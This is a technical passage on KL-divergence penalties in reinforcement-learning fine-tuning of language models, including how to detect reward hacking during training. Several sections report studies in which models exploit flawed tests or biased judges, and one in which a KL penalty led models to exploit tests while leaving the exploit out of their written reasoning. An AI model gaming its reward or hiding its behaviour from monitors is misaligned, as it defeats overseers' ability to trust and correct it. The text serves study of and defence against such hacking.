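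None of these experiments included k2. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, Ou, Han and colleagues (2025) compared all three estimators on Sudoku, using a model that fills in a whole text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. Training was stable with k2, collapsed with k1 and stalled with k3. Their method estimates one log-ratio for the whole response, so k3's exponential term can become very large. If a response's log-ratio is −20 nats, k2 is 200 and k3 is about 485 million. The result is a good reason to avoid k3 for whole responses, but it is weaker evidence about the usual token-by-token version.

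*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends putting k1 in the reward until training libraries adopt the corrected k3. That advice suits methods that don't divide the advantages, but standard GRPO should be an exception because of the collapses seen with it.

| Samples | Advantages not divided by the standard deviation | Advantages divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| From the current policy | k1 in the reward | k1 subtracted after computing the advantage, summed over the remaining tokens |
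| From an older policy | k1 in the reward, or corrected k3 in the loss | The same sum, multiplied by the token's probability ratio, or corrected k3 in the loss |

When samples are fresh, k2 is a simple penalty to use in the loss and gives the right gradient for each token. All of these options need only the log-probabilities that training already computes, so trainers have little reason to keep using k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward.

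### A fixed coefficient or a fixed distance

With a fixed β, the trainer decides how much reward each nat costs, and the run determines how far the policy moves. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β after each batch:

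error = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

new β = old β · (1 + 0.1 · error)

Suppose the target is 6 nats and the measured divergence is 9. The error is 0.5, the limit reduces it to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. A measurement of 6.6 nats would raise β by 1%. Since β never changes by more than 2% per update, one noisy measurement does little harm, but doubling β takes at least 35 updates. If the policy finds an exploit that changes its behaviour within ten updates, the controller will respond too late.

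The controller also loosens the anchor at the start of training. The policy begins at zero nats, well below the target, so β falls by 2% per update and reaches 13% of its initial value after 100 such updates. A lower limit on β prevents it from falling this far.

The controller is harmful when the penalty is faulty. With k1 in the loss, raising β does not pull the policy back, so the controller may keep raising β once the divergence passes the target. If this continues for 200 updates, β and the noise it adds to the gradient would both be more than 50 times as large.

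A target is most useful when earlier runs have shown how far the policy can move before its true performance falls, as in the curves Gao and colleagues measured. Without this information, choosing 6 nats is as arbitrary as choosing a β of 0.1. The target also has to suit the length of the responses. Six nats allow a substantial change to a two-sentence answer but average only 0.0006 nats per token over 10,000 tokens of reasoning. Like any limit on divergence, a target holds back improvements as well as exploits.

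### Why a coefficient from one recipe fails in another

Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Even with identical rewards, the same β can produce penalties of different strengths.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards, so the relative strength of a penalty in the loss varies from prompt to prompt. Yao and colleagues show that, with pass-or-fail rewards, this division makes GRPO in effect maximise 2 · arcsin(√p) instead of the success rate p. That curve is steepest near p = 0 and p = 1, so the penalty is relatively weak on prompts that the policy almost always fails or almost always solves.

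Whether the penalty goes in the reward or the loss can make an even larger difference. Suppose a 1,000-token response has an average log-ratio of 0.01 nats per token. In the reward, the penalty is 10β and affects the weight of every token in the response. In the loss, k2 gives a typical token a weight of only about 0.01β, a thousand times less. Subtracting the group's average score removes the part of the reward penalty that all the responses share, so the difference is smaller in practice but still grows with response length.

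*What Broke & Why* notes that three popular training libraries produce different results from the same recipe because they average the loss over tokens in different ways. It recommends recording the estimator, its placement and the averaging method for every run. A published β is of little use to others without these details.

A trainer who borrows a recipe can instead adjust β in short runs until the new policy diverges from the reference model about as much as the original did, if the developers reported that divergence. If they reported only β, a short sweep over several powers of ten is more informative than copying their value. DeepSeek found that the best penalty strength can also vary by domain within one run.

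### Relaxing the penalty where the reference is unsure

A uniform penalty applies to every token, although a response may need to differ from the reference at only a few. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud studied this mismatch using addition in *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025). They trained an 85-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to add numbers of up to seven digits by writing out each step, then used reinforcement learning to teach it eight-digit sums, with a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise.

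Most failures came from a few "critical tokens", where the model had to decide whether to copy another digit or treat the number as a shorter one. A mistake there nearly always led to a wrong result. The original model was also much less certain at these points than elsewhere, so the researchers multiplied each token's penalty by

(1 − H / H_max)^150

Here H is the entropy of the reference's next-token distribution, and H_max is the highest possible entropy. The expression in brackets measures the reference's certainty. The large exponent makes the weight fall quickly as certainty drops. A certainty of 0.999 gives a weight of 0.86, 0.99 gives 0.22, and 0.9 gives almost zero. The model's certainty was on average 0.13 lower at critical tokens than elsewhere, so there was practically no penalty on them.

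The model learned eight-digit addition significantly better with this weighting than with a uniform penalty. Under the uniform penalty, its probability of choosing the right critical token often fell back toward its starting value. In another test, exponents from 10 to 500 all gave slightly better results than a uniform penalty, though with wide margins of error, and an exponent of 10,000 gave much worse results. The uniform penalty was strong, with a coefficient of 5 (50,000 times the one NVIDIA used in its long run), so a weaker one might have achieved some of the same gain. The main comparison also did not include a run without a penalty.

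The method suits this task because the reference model gives one choice high probability at almost every other token. In advice or fiction, many words could come next at most points, so the weighting would remove the penalty from much of the response. The weighting relaxes the penalty wherever the reference spreads its probability over several tokens, even if the new choice leads to an exploit. If the reference gives a wrong token high probability, the full penalty remains, a problem that Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge.

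### When changing only the answer is cheap

The opposite problem arises when a small change earns a large reward. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied training without access to correct answers. In the usual form of this method, the model answers each problem several times, and the responses that agree with the majority earn the reward. A policy can therefore earn the full reward by giving the same answer to every problem.

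A KL penalty summed over tokens does little to prevent this, because the policy can give a fixed answer by departing from the reference only at the end. Reasoning differently adds more to the penalty, since it requires departures at many tokens. With the β of 0.005 that Ye and colleagues used, raising the probability of a one-token answer from one in a thousand to near certainty adds only about 0.03 points to the penalty, while agreeing with the majority earns 1 point.

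Their measurements fit this account. During training with majority voting, divergence rose sharply on answer tokens and much more slowly on reasoning tokens. In a longer run, accuracy fell almost to zero even though overall divergence was low. Averaging divergence over all tokens could have hidden the change, since answers make up a small part of the text.

Ye and colleagues used the answer to determine the reward, but applied the update only to the reasoning and the formatting around the answer, not to the answer tokens. They also gave partial credit according to how common an answer was, and had the model compare pairs of its own solutions to get more votes. With all three changes, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model averaged 43.3% over nine benchmarks, compared with 41.4% for the best majority-voting checkpoint and 43.9% for training with correct answers. When the answer tokens were trained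 too, the average fell by 1.1 points and the collapse returned. Training stayed stable when answer tokens received a quarter of the usual reward update, but it deteriorated at half and collapsed quickly at three quarters.

Another option, which they did not test, is a much stronger KL penalty on the answer alone. After sound reasoning, the reference would usually write the same answer as the policy, so a correct answer would incur almost no penalty. An answer that ignores the reasoning would be improbable under the reference, so its penalty would be large. For the one-token answer above, β would have to be about 0.15 on that token to cancel the full point of reward. The policy could still avoid the penalty by writing reasoning that leads to the fixed answer, but that would require changing many more tokens.

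### Penalties on written reasoning

In these experiments the policy kept its reasoning close to the reference and changed its answers. The same can happen when a model learns to exploit a faulty test, and then its reasoning no longer reveals what it is doing. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) investigated this in *KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness* (June 2026), where "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its output.

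Researchers trained models on programming problems whose tests had known flaws. The instructions described the flaws and told the model not to exploit them, but the problems were so hard that it could solve fewer than 2% of them honestly. The model earned a reward for passing the tests and a further reward for formatting its reasoning correctly. The main experiment trained a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model with and without a KL penalty in the loss, using three random seeds, and there was one similar comparison on a Qwen 2.5 model of the same size. The penalty had a coefficient (β) of 0.02 and covered the whole response, including the reasoning. A judge model classed the reasoning as unfaithful if it did not match the output, for example if the model exploited a flaw without mentioning it.

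The models learned to exploit the tests with or without the penalty. The Olmo model's reasoning generally reflected what it did when there was no penalty, but was less faithful with the penalty in all three seeds. The Qwen model's reasoning was unfaithful about 70% of the time without the penalty and nearly 100% of the time with it.

UK AISI's preferred explanation is that the model could use the exploit without writing about it. Mentioning the exploit therefore earned no extra reward but incurred a penalty, because the reference model would rarely write such reasoning. The divergence on reasoning tokens was indeed much lower when the reasoning was unfaithful. In a separate test, three commercial models almost always found known exploits without any written reasoning. If an exploit were too hard to find without written reasoning, the reward would favour keeping the reasoning that led to it.

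Applying the penalty only to the output roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning, to about 50%. The remaining unfaithfulness is puzzling, since the Olmo model's reasoning was faithful without a penalty. The output and the reasoning come from the same parameters, so a penalty on one may affect the other.

How the penalty is applied may also matter. The reference model is probably more likely to write an exploit after reasoning that states the plan, so honest reasoning should reduce the divergence on the output. When the penalty is in the loss, each token is penalized separately, so the reasoning gets no credit for this reduction. It would get that credit if the output penalty were in the reward, or summed over later tokens as Yao and colleagues propose. UK AISI did not test either version.

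The researchers tried penalising unfaithful reasoning directly. They subtracted 0.5 points when the judge found a mismatch, while a successful exploit earned 4 points, and the reasoning became almost entirely faithful. But they used the same judge to apply the penalty and measure the result, so the model may partly have learned to satisfy the judge. The researchers were unsure about the side effects of training on faithfulness.

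Models that exploited the tests and openly described doing so in their reasoning showed about three times as much misaligned behaviour on separate evaluations as models that hid it. This is possibly because reasoning openly about exploiting tests teaches a model a more general habit. The exploits were few, easy and worked on every problem, so the results may not carry over to more varied training.

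If people or a monitoring model will read the reasoning to look for exploits, the safer choice on this evidence is to apply the KL penalty only to the output, or not at all. Without a penalty, the reasoning may gradually become harder to read. Trainers can check for this by reading samples, but reasoning that has stopped mentioning an exploit looks normal.

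## Telling reward exploitation from real improvement during a run

During a run, trainers usually watch the training reward and the KL divergence from the reference model. Both rise whether the policy is getting better at the task or exploiting the reward. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, M and Karmakar (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with GRPO for 400 steps on short Python problems, with a small KL penalty. They ran every program it wrote against real tests to record what the two curves leave out.

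In three of their four runs, the reward came from a deliberately simple reward model that predicted test results from surface features of the code. They first fitted it to 1,600 programs generated by the starting model. They kept it frozen in one run and refitted it every 25 steps in the other two, using a tenth of the recent programs. One of these two runs used real test results for the refitting, and the other used a judge model's predictions of them. In the fourth run, the reward was the real test results. In the table, "executed reward" is the score on the real tests.

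| Source of the reward | Final training reward | Final executed reward | Best executed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Refitted on a judge's guesses | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Refitted on test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| Test results | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

Under the frozen model, the training reward rose from 0.442 to 0.615. The executed reward also rose at first, then collapsed as the policy settled on fragments of about 17 tokens. By then the policy was only 1.35 nats from the starting model. To go from solving a problem 10% of the time to always solving it, a policy has to move at least 2.3 nats from its reference, so a cap on this distance tight enough to prevent the collapse would also prevent that improvement.

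Each run had a single seed, and even the run rewarded with test results ended well below its best score. The best score is the highest of many noisy averages, so luck probably explains part of the drop in every run. Comparing the final scores, 0.063 and 0.460, is fairer, and the difference is still very large.

M and Karmakar had also proposed an alarm based on a drift statistic, the average size of the reward model's errors on newly executed programs at each refit. They predicted that it would have a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with the gap between training and executed reward, but over 15 refits the correlation was 0.06. Fifteen points are too few to rule out a correlation of 0.5, but the result gives trainers no reason to rely on the alarm. One weakness may be that it counts underrated good programs as well as overrated bad ones. A simpler sign of exploitation is the average training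 score of the same executed programs minus their average test score.

### A stronger judge on held-out prompts

When no test can verify a response, a stronger judge can be used instead. In the Rubric Dropout experiments, Yang and colleagues graded responses to held-out prompts every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger one. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much per token, which is affordable for occasional checks but not for every training response. In the medical run with the largest model and no dropout, both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to decline. The training judge's score kept rising to 72%.

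Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias in the stronger judge could not produce this pattern, because it would only shift the whole curve up or down. But a judge that penalizes long answers would give lower scores as the answers grow, which could also bend its curve downward. They acknowledge that the two curves cannot rule out errors that change with the policy, so they also looked at the responses. Late in the science run without dropout, every response reached the length limit, and many consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

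A judge's accuracy on ordinary responses is a poor guide to how well it withstands training. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how well their judges agreed with medical and science experts, using a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. The weak training judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, only 3 to 7 points below the members of the outside panel, but it was far easier to exploit in training than the strong judge. The strong judge agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did, so in the runs that used the strong judge, the panel provided a second opinion but not a clearly better one.

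Before the run, a trainer can put a judge under mild optimization pressure by having it pick the best of several outputs. M and Karmakar had a model write up to 32 programs for each problem, had a judge pick one without running any, and then tested the pick. When Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between two programs, its picks earned 83.5% of the reward that perfect picks would have earned. When it chose among 32, they earned 72.9%. For the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, the drop from 85.5% to 82.1% was within the margin of error. The measurements cost tens of dollars. They can reveal only the judge's errors on programs the model already writes, and training may lead the model to write others.

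### Comparing answers without the rubric

A stronger judge that grades against the same rubric will miss whatever the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore also asked their panel to rate whole answers without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, the overall rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 after training with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Ratings fell for all four trained models, including the two whose rubric scores from the panel rose throughout training.

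Such comparisons take little enough compute to repeat at a few checkpoints. Each pair needs two calls per judge, with the answers in opposite orders, because judges can favour whichever answer comes first. The results also depend on the judges' instructions, which in this experiment favoured short, accurate answers. A trainer can repeat the comparison with neutral wording to see how much the instructions affect the results.

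### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. It measures how closely the policy's ordinary answers resemble those it would give if it could see the rubric:

1. Put each prompt's rubric into the policy's instructions and sample ten responses. Mahmoud and colleagues used 300 held-out prompts.
2. Compute the average log-probability per token of each response under the current policy, once with the rubric in the instructions and once without.
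3. Subtract the figure with the rubric from the figure without it, and average over all responses.

If a response averages −0.5 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, its gap is −0.4. The average gap is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it.

Across the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's rubric score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Two curves that rise and then level off will often correlate strongly, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. With the weak judge, the gap and the panel's score both peaked in the middle of the run, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end. In every run, the gap and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other. For medical policies of three sizes, stopping at the gap's peak would have given up at most 0.13% in panel score, compared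 with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training reward's peak. Both losses are small because the panel's score declined only slightly.

The gap works as a guide because the policy answers well when it can see the rubric. Throughout training with the weak judge, the panel scored its medical answers at 0.75 to 0.83 when it could see the rubric, about twice its best score without it. If training had also taught the policy to use exploits when it could see the rubric, the gap could have closed without real improvement. A trainer should therefore grade some of the rubric-guided responses from time to time.

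The gap also does not reflect anything the rubric omits. In the medical run with the strong judge, it kept narrowing until the end, even though the answers had become worse by the panel's rubric-free ratings. It helps detect a judge that misapplies a sound rubric, but it cannot be used with a reward that has no written criteria.

### Gradient norm and response length

Most training software already records the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient. Ackermann and colleagues found that the norm increased as true accuracy fell when a small model learned to fool its judge on school mathematics. But their reset experiments showed that it also jumps when the policy is just learning quickly, and that it can stay small on a flat but wrong maximum. A sudden rise is a reason to read some responses, though they are still worth reading when the norm is small.

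Length is just as ambiguous. Medical answers grew most with the weak judge, to 4.1 times their original length, but the collapse under the frozen code reward came with very short outputs. Longer responses can also be useful. In *JustRL* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model reached 55% with a simple recipe but levelled off at 50% when the recipe penalised overlong responses. *JustRL* suggests that the penalty pushed the model toward short answers before it had explored what worked. Penalising length whenever it rises may therefore suppress an improvement.

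### Searching the transcripts

Reading responses can catch an exploit that every score misses, but a run may produce millions of responses. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an AI agent could search for exploits. They built CHERRL, a training environment in which one judge scores responses against a rubric and another adds a bonus of 0.5 for a known, irrelevant feature. The feature was a set of words, a blessing, self-praise or a rigid format.

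Because the researchers could see the score without the bonus, they could identify when the hacking began: the first step at which the bonus added about 0.1 to the average reward and the feature appeared in roughly 15% to 30% of the highest-scoring responses. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. Within each of the two datasets, the model started exploiting features sooner when they more often accompanied good answers early in training. Self-praise, which at first accompanied good answers less often than bad ones, took more than 450 steps on both datasets.

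The detection agent saw the prompts, responses, rubrics, step numbers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It could compare checkpoints and write its own analysis programs. The better version of the agent cost about five cents per run, and its estimate of when hacking began was off by an average of 20 steps. General-purpose coding agents also detected all six cases of hacking, but their estimates were off by 33 to 70 steps on average. Two simpler monitors read three responses at each of 16 fixed steps, without comparing steps, and each missed three of the six cases. They cost less than a cent, and showing one of them the score did not help.

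All six test runs contained hacking, so the experiment does not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The agent was better at identifying when an exploit began than what it was. In the run that rewarded blessings, for example, it reported "meta-commentary padding". A trainer who stopped rewarding that kind of padding would have left the bias toward blessings in place.

A person can use the same search strategy by comparing early and late responses to find a suspicious habit, counting how often it appears at widely spaced checkpoints, and then reading closely where the count starts to rise. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints is not enough. An agent that did so in an exploratory run dated the hacking to step 631, although it had begun around step 116.

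### Testing whether the anchor holds back real gains

None of these signs reveals what the policy would have learned with a weaker anchor. In the path-finding experiments of Wang and colleagues, for example, models with a KL penalty never reached the perfect training accuracy of those without one. To look for that kind of loss in a real run, a trainer can continue from one checkpoint with different penalties:

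1. Save a checkpoint along with its optimiser state. Start branches from it at the current β, half of β and zero, using the same reference model and prompts. Run at least three random seeds of each.
2. Give every branch the same amount of processor time. Equal numbers of steps would favour a branch that writes longer responses, since each of its steps uses more computation.
3. Check that the branches end at different divergences from the reference. If they do not, β was having little effect and the test says nothing about the anchor.
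4. Have judges that played no part in training compare each branch's answers with the starting checkpoint's on held-out prompts, without the rubric. Use executed tests or expert answers wherever they exist.
5. Have people read the responses that the reference finds least likely, mixed with ordinary ones and without branch labels. Rank them by average log-probability per token, because the total would mostly select the longest.

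An anchor is most likely to suppress responses that are unlikely under the reference model, so good answers among these responses suggest that the anchor is holding back improvements. Padding in ordinary prose will rarely appear among them, so people should also read some of the responses with the highest training scores.

The test is biased toward loosening the anchor, because a branch without a KL penalty can move further from the responses on which the judges are known to work. In the experiments with phone and website agents, Yang and colleagues found that a KL penalty made offline scores a better predictor of success on real tasks. Executed tests and human readers therefore matter most for the branch without a penalty.

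Short branches can also miss late exploits. Three of the six cases in CHERRL began after step 200. Timing also varies between repeated runs of the same recipe. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) trained models on programming problems and recorded when at least half of the responses exploited the tests. For eight recipes with ten runs each, the median starting step of five runs differed from that of the other five by 24% on average. A simulator fitted to ten runs of a smaller model estimated the median to within 11%. It could help a trainer choose a branch length if they can already detect the exploit.

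### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A model is learning to give advice from a rubric reward, and each branch runs for 200 steps with three seeds. The training reward ends at 0.64 with the current β, 0.68 with β halved, and 0.74 with β set to zero. The table shows four possible results with these training rewards. Each percentage is the share of 400 held-out prompts on which an outside panel prefers the branch's answer to the starting checkpoint's, so 50% means no change.

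| Current β | Half β | Zero | What people find | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 61% | 66% | Unlikely responses are mostly good | Loosen |
| 41% | 30% | 18% | Unlikely responses contain strange, invented citations | Tighten |
| 40% | 38% | 37% | Padding in ordinary prose in every branch | Repair the reward |
| 51% | 52% | 49% | No consistent difference | Stop |

With 400 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 points. If the seeds differ by a standard deviation of 3 points, averaging three of them adds a standard error of 1.7 points. The combined standard error is about 3 points, so a win rate should be at least 6 points from 50% before the trainer treats it as a change. The difference between two branches has a standard error of up to 4.3 points, so it should be more than about 8 points before the trainer treats it as real.

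The trainer should loosen the penalty by halving β, then continue monitoring. Half of β scores 9 points higher than the current setting, which is just enough to act on. Removing the penalty adds another 5 points, but that could be chance.

The policy gets worse even at the current β, and weaker penalties do more damage. A stronger penalty should discourage the exploit, because the exploit is improbable under the reference model. No branch has tested a stronger penalty, so the trainer should run another branch at twice the current β before continuing. That branch should start from the same checkpoint as the others, because later policies have already learned the exploit.

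**The reward needs repair** if the policy gets worse by about the same amount at every penalty strength β. The padding is already common under the reference model, so a penalty strong enough to suppress it would probably suppress everything else too. The trainer should change the rubric or the judge, return to the starting checkpoint and repeat the test.

The trainer should stop the run if the training reward rises but nobody can find a better answer. The evaluation could still have missed a gain of a few points. Using 1,600 prompts would reduce the standard error of each win rate only to about 2.1 points, because the variation between seeds would remain. If a gain that small is not worth the computation, the trainer should keep the starting checkpoint.

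Real differences are often smaller than these. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without a KL penalty. The model averaged 53.4% over five benchmarks with the penalty and 54.0% without it, though it did slightly better with the penalty on one of the five. A difference of that size would give a trainer no reason to change β. Nine branches of 200 steps take about as much computation as 1,800 ordinary steps, so the full test makes sense only for a long run.

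### When the outside judges share the bias

The decision to loosen depends on the outside panel judging correctly. If its members favor padding as much as the training judge does, the branch at zero could reach 66% by padding its answers.

Using more judges reduces this risk less than their number suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judge models labelled 1,000 items with known answers, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. With an average correlation of 0.39 between two judges' errors, the panel was worth

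9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent judges

By the same formula, a panel of three is worth about 1.7. Adding prompts does not help either, because it makes the measurement more precise without removing the bias.

CHERRL gives an example of a misleading outside judge. On a test of checkable instructions, the model trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 for the model trained without a planted bias. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark scored by a judge model, the self-praising model scored higher, with 10.5 compared with 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge happened to reward the same exploit.

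Before the branching test, a trainer can check the outside judges for known biases by adding an empty summary or a sentence of self-praise to each of 100 good answers, then asking the judges to choose between the original and altered versions. If a judge often picks the altered version, the trainer should not rely on it when deciding whether to loosen the anchor. This check works only for biases that somebody has thought of, so people should also compare a sample of the answers.

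Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people compare 100 pairs from the branch at zero and prefer its answers 44% of the time, while the panel prefers them 66% of the time. The human figure has a standard error of 5 points, so it does not show that the answers got worse. But it is 22 points below the panel's, a gap of nearly four standard errors, which is hard to explain by chance. The trainer should then leave β alone, find out what the panel is rewarding, and check whether the training judge rewards it too.
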